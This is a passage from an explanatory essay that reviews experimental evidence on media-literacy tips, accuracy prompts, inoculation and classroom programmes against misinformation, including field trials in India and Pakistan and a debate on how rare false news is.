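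Several teams have used signal detection methods to pool experiments, but the published results cover inoculation rather than tips. Inoculation means warning people in advance about manipulative techniques and how they work, often through a game or a short video. An early reanalysis of seven papers by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that such games don't improve people's ability to tell true news from false. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improve this ability. They also found that inoculation worked "without inducing response bias" (quoted in Stafford, *Helping people spot misinformation*). The benefit is still disputed, since Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining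 the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game helped people with Indian headlines.

In December 2024, Pfänder and Altay registered a plan for an equivalent analysis that includes tips, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024). They planned to collect the raw ratings from many experiments and estimate how each intervention changed both d′ and the threshold. On a four-point scale, they count ratings of 3 and 4 as belief, the same split as in the rough calculation above. By June 2025 they had the data from all three of the 2020 experiments. In their conference slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (2025), they wrote that it was "not (yet) clear" whether interventions help people discriminate better or just make them more sceptical. The finished analysis doesn't appear in Pfänder's list of publications, which runs into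 2026.

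## Evidence from field trials, sharing and browsing

In their US survey, Guess and colleagues found that the tips had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share false headlines, or on their later visits to false news, mainstream news or fact-checking sites. The tips did make people more willing to share mainstream headlines and less willing to share hyperpartisan ones.

The increase for mainstream news is a little odd, because the same people had just rated mainstream headlines as slightly less accurate. Evidently, people consider more than accuracy when they decide what to share.

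Neither null result is strong evidence that behaviour stayed the same. The researchers could follow browsing only for respondents who had agreed to let YouGov record it, and those people had averaged less than half a visit each to false news sites before the survey, so the tips had little to reduce. When the survey measured sharing intentions, all respondents had just rated accuracy, which may have made them more careful about what they would share whether or not they had seen the tips.

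### What the tips might do to everyday reading

The researchers also used the browsing records to project that the tips would slightly raise the share of stories people judge correctly. A judgement is correct if the reader believes a story from a credible source or disbelieves one from a dubious source. The table restates the projection per 1,000 stories, and its last row is calculated by subtraction.

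| Out of 1,000 stories | Without the tips | With the tips |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 629 | 646 |
| Dubious but believed | 61 | 49 |
| Credible but doubted | 310 | 305 |

The tips would prevent 17 mistakes per 1,000 stories. Five of these depend on readers trusting prominent outlets slightly more, which the researchers say "may" happen. Most of the mistakes readers would still make involve wrongly doubting credible stories, which the tips barely address. Readers make this mistake about six times as often as they wrongly believe dubious stories.

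The projection assumes that people judge stories in a feed as they judge headlines in a survey, and that they keep reading the same outlets. It also uses an outlet's reputation as a proxy for whether each story is true. It can forecast everyday reading only if the effect lasts, but about two-thirds of the gain in discernment disappeared within three weeks.

It also implies that people come across a fairly large number of dubious stories. If they believed these as often as they believed the survey's false headlines (32%), about 190 of every 1,000 stories they saw would have to be dubious for them to believe 61. The number would be lower if slanted stories are easier to believe than false ones, but the tips can achieve less when dubious stories are rarer.

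### Experiments on sharing

*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reported a larger test of sharing, with 34,286 social media users. Each participant saw ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19. One group rated the headlines' accuracy, and three groups said how likely they would be to share them. Of those three, one had no preparation, one first read four of Facebook's tips, and one first rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, as a reminder to think about accuracy.

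Both the tips and the reminder widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines. The reminder widened it by 0.171, more than twice the 0.076 for the tips.

This makes the 2018 sharing result harder to interpret. If rating one headline is enough to change what people say they would share, the Americans who saw no tips had already received something like the stronger treatment. That would have made it hard to detect an effect of the tips on sharing false news.

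The reminder worked best in countries where people were willing to share many headlines they could have recognised as false, while the tips' effect didn't vary significantly between countries. Arechar and colleagues think they may have underestimated the tips, because some of the advice was about checking sources and the headlines came without any. Even so, people in every country were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. The researchers conclude that teaching people to spot falsehoods is unlikely, on its own, to stop misinformation spreading, which seems right if many people share without considering accuracy.

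Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, tested Facebook's tips on Facebook users through an automated Messenger chat. They first tried 40 combinations of messages and labels on 4,761 people. The tips and an accuracy reminder performed best among the messages, so they tested both again on a new sample of 10,531 people, divided between several treatments and a control group. Participants saw two true and two false posts about COVID-19 before the treatment and four new posts after it.

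In the control group, people wanted to share 46.6% of the false posts. The tips lowered this by 2.0 percentage points (standard error 1.1) and the reminder by 2.3 points (standard error 1.0). Only the reminder's effect was statistically significant, but the estimates are so close that there is little reason from this experiment to prefer either one. Neither measurably reduced sharing of true posts. An earlier version of the paper, *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Africa*, reported a 7.5% relative drop in false sharing from the tips, compared with about 4.3% based on the later figures.

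The effect of the tips also varied between users. Offer-Westort and colleagues used the first sample to predict who would do better with the tips than with the reminder, and checked the predictions on the second. The tips worked considerably better for about a fifth of users, who wanted to share 49.0% of false posts after the tips and 55.5% after the reminder. These users tended to have weaker digital skills, so they may have needed to learn what to look for. The researchers hadn't preregistered this analysis, but testing it on new people makes it more credible than an ordinary search through subgroups.

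All of these experiments measured what people said they would share. The best evidence on actual sharing comes from two advertising trials reported in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024). The advertisements reminded people to think about accuracy but did not teach Facebook's tips. The Facebook trial covered about 33 million users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the advertisements reduced the chance of sharing more of it in the next hour by 2.6%. The Twitter trial covered about 76,000 users, and the reduction was 3.7% to 6.3% among active users who had previously shared misinformation.

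These are relative reductions, so on Facebook about 97 of every 100 people who would have shared something false still did. The effect is small, but an advertisement costs little and can reach millions of people. A campaign built on the tips might do as well, but we can't know from these trials.

### Field trials in South Asia

Three field trials in India and Pakistan tested teaching that was more personal or more sustained than a page of tips: *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021), *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (Ali and Qazi, 2021), and *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025). Effects are in standard deviations.

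| | Participants | Teaching | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badrinathan | 1,224 people in Bihar, India | One hour in person, at home | No detectable average effect |
| Ali and Qazi, video | 250 social media users in Lahore, Pakistan, and 250 controls | Three-minute video | No detectable effect |
| Ali and Qazi, video and feedback | Another 250 users, same controls | The video, then feedback on the viewer's own answers | +0.14 on recognising fake news |
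| Amar and colleagues | 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in Bihar | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks | +0.32 on discernment |

During India's 2019 election, Badrinathan sent trainers to people's homes to explain how to use a fact-checking website and how to search for the origin of a photograph. These skills are closer to a fact-checker's methods than most of Facebook's tips. The training didn't help on average, and supporters of the ruling BJP became worse at recognising false stories that suited their party. So an hour of instruction can fail where a page of tips did, and it may make some people defensive.

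The Lahore video covered untrustworthy sources, poor presentation and emotive or biased content, much like Facebook's tips. People in the feedback group judged three fake stories before watching it. An interviewer then went through those stories with them, told them which they had got right, and pointed out the clues in each. The benefit was as large four to six weeks after the first follow-up (0.15 standard deviations) as at that follow-up (0.12). People who received feedback were also less likely to say they would discuss the stories with friends and family, but no less likely to say they would share them on social media.

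It is less clear that feedback improved judgement overall. Ali and Qazi report a gain of 0.076 standard deviations across all stories, significant only at the 10% level. But the two follow-ups contained 11 fake stories and six true ones, so someone who called more stories fake would have scored better. The researchers show that random guessing can't explain their results, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that careful readers became more suspicious of all stories. Women in the feedback group seemed to become more sceptical of both true and fake news, while men and people with better digital skills improved most.

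The classroom programme in Bihar, which borders Uttar Pradesh, is the strongest evidence that teaching can work where the tips did not. Amar and colleagues randomly chose about half of 583 villages for lessons on health misinformation, and students in the other villages took conversational English. Only 11.5% of the students had their own mobile phone. The misinformation lessons covered how to check sources and claims, why people believe what suits them, and how to talk to relatives who spread rumours. They also included homework and acting out family arguments.

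In the weeks after the course, the researchers asked about eight health claims, six of which the lessons hadn't covered. Students who had taken the course were better at separating true claims from false ones and more selective about what they would share (by 0.21 standard deviations). Four months later, the researchers phoned 2,059 students and found that the effect was still 0.26 on health claims and was 0.31 on political stories that had spread during the 2024 election, although the course had avoided politics. Parents had improved too, by 0.27 on health claims, perhaps because students brought home summary sheets and homework.

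The evidence on behaviour is weaker. In one test, students entered a lottery and chose between a newspaper subscription and an entertainment magazine. In another, they could volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help the local government counter rumours. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Boys became more willing to take part, but girls did not, which Amar and colleagues attribute to social limits on girls' public activity.

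Length may explain why six hours of classes succeeded and one hour of home training failed. Sample size doesn't, because Badrinathan's trial was large enough to detect an effect of 0.32 easily. Amar and colleagues also found no benefit among students who attended only one class, and most outcomes improved only among those who attended at least three. However, students chose how often to attend, and the keenest might have improved more anyway.

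The trials also differed in age group, subject and setting. The Bihar students were teenagers in a government-backed course with a certificate at the end, and their specially recruited teachers included journalists and fact-checkers. The English teachers came from a different pool, so the teachers rather than the lessons may explain some of the effect. The Lahore results suggest that feedback matters even when teaching is short. A follow-on study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy, according to Schoenberger in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. That comparison should help to show which parts of a course are effective.

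### Whether to teach everyone

Guess and colleagues argued in 2020 that brief lessons could be a cost-effective defence against false news, because companies can distribute them to almost everyone. *Information resilience*, a 2026 report to Australia's National Science and Technology Council by Newman, Ecker and colleagues, makes a broader version of this case. It recommends combining school lessons, short warnings and prompts online, and corrections after a falsehood has spread. It cites a test in which 97% of 2,115 Australian adults had a poor or limited ability to verify information online, and a survey in which only 24% of students aged 8 to 16 had received a lesson in the past year on judging news stories.

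Those figures show that many people lack the skills, but not how often this leads them to believe something false. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, argue that it can't happen often, because misinformation is a small part of most people's news. They conclude that increasing trust in reliable news would do more good than reducing belief in false news.

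Suppose 50 of every 1,000 stories are false, close to what Acerbi and his co-authors assume. At the rate of belief in the 2018 US survey, people would wrongly believe 16 of them, so even a perfect lesson in spotting false news could prevent only 16 mistakes. Raising belief in the 950 true stories from 57% to 59% would prevent 19. The tips lowered belief in false headlines by 7 points, which would prevent three or four mistakes. They also lowered belief in mainstream headlines by 2 points, which would add 19 mistakes if the drop applied equally to well-known and little-known outlets. The case for the tips therefore depends on belief in headlines from well-known outlets not falling, and it seemed not to.

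Newman and colleagues reply that small harms can add up across a population. That is true, but small losses of trust in accurate news also add up.

Nyhan's later work puts more weight on how rare false news is. He, Ceren Budak and three other colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), published in *Nature*. They found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated among a small group with strong motives to seek it out. A lesson for everyone would then mostly reach people who don't need it and might not interest the few who do. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues instead want to hold platforms accountable for supplying this content to its heaviest consumers, and to make companies share more data with researchers.

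This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Nyhan, Guess and Reifler had already found that a small group of Americans accounted for much of the reading of untrustworthy sites in 2016, and the 2020 paper acknowledged that people read far more mainstream news than false news. But it also presented poor digital literacy as an important cause of belief in misinformation, which is harder to reconcile with an audience that actively looks for it.

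More recent evidence also suggests that the average effect of social media on misperceptions is small. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined records of online activity with two large American panel surveys, one during the 2020 election and the other during the pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This makes it less likely that either mass education or a redesigned feed would make the average American much better informed. It doesn't rule out serious harm among the heaviest consumers of false news, whom Budak, Nyhan and colleagues worry about most.

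*Interventions to counter misinformation* (2024), a review by Robert Blair, Jessica Gottlieb, Nyhan and others, compares what works in richer and poorer countries. Across 176 experimental estimates, it found the most consistent support for warning people about misinformation in advance and for correcting it afterwards. Amar and colleagues summarise the review as finding modest benefits from media literacy lessons in richer countries and none in any trial in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). That summary is too sweeping, because the tips improved discernment in the Indian online survey, and Amar and colleagues themselves cite gains of 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations from a four-minute video in Côte d'Ivoire.

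The rarity argument is also much weaker in places like Bihar. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for it comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that evidence concerns what people see online. In the Bihar trial, 55% of students in the comparison group believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. Few of them used the internet, so a course in school could help them far more than changes to a platform's feed.

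Amar and colleagues estimate that the programme cost about $4.84 per student, and that it would cost less than $1 if existing public school teachers taught it and start-up expenses were left out. But they recruited their own teachers because public school teachers in Bihar are overworked and often absent, so the cheaper version has not been tested.
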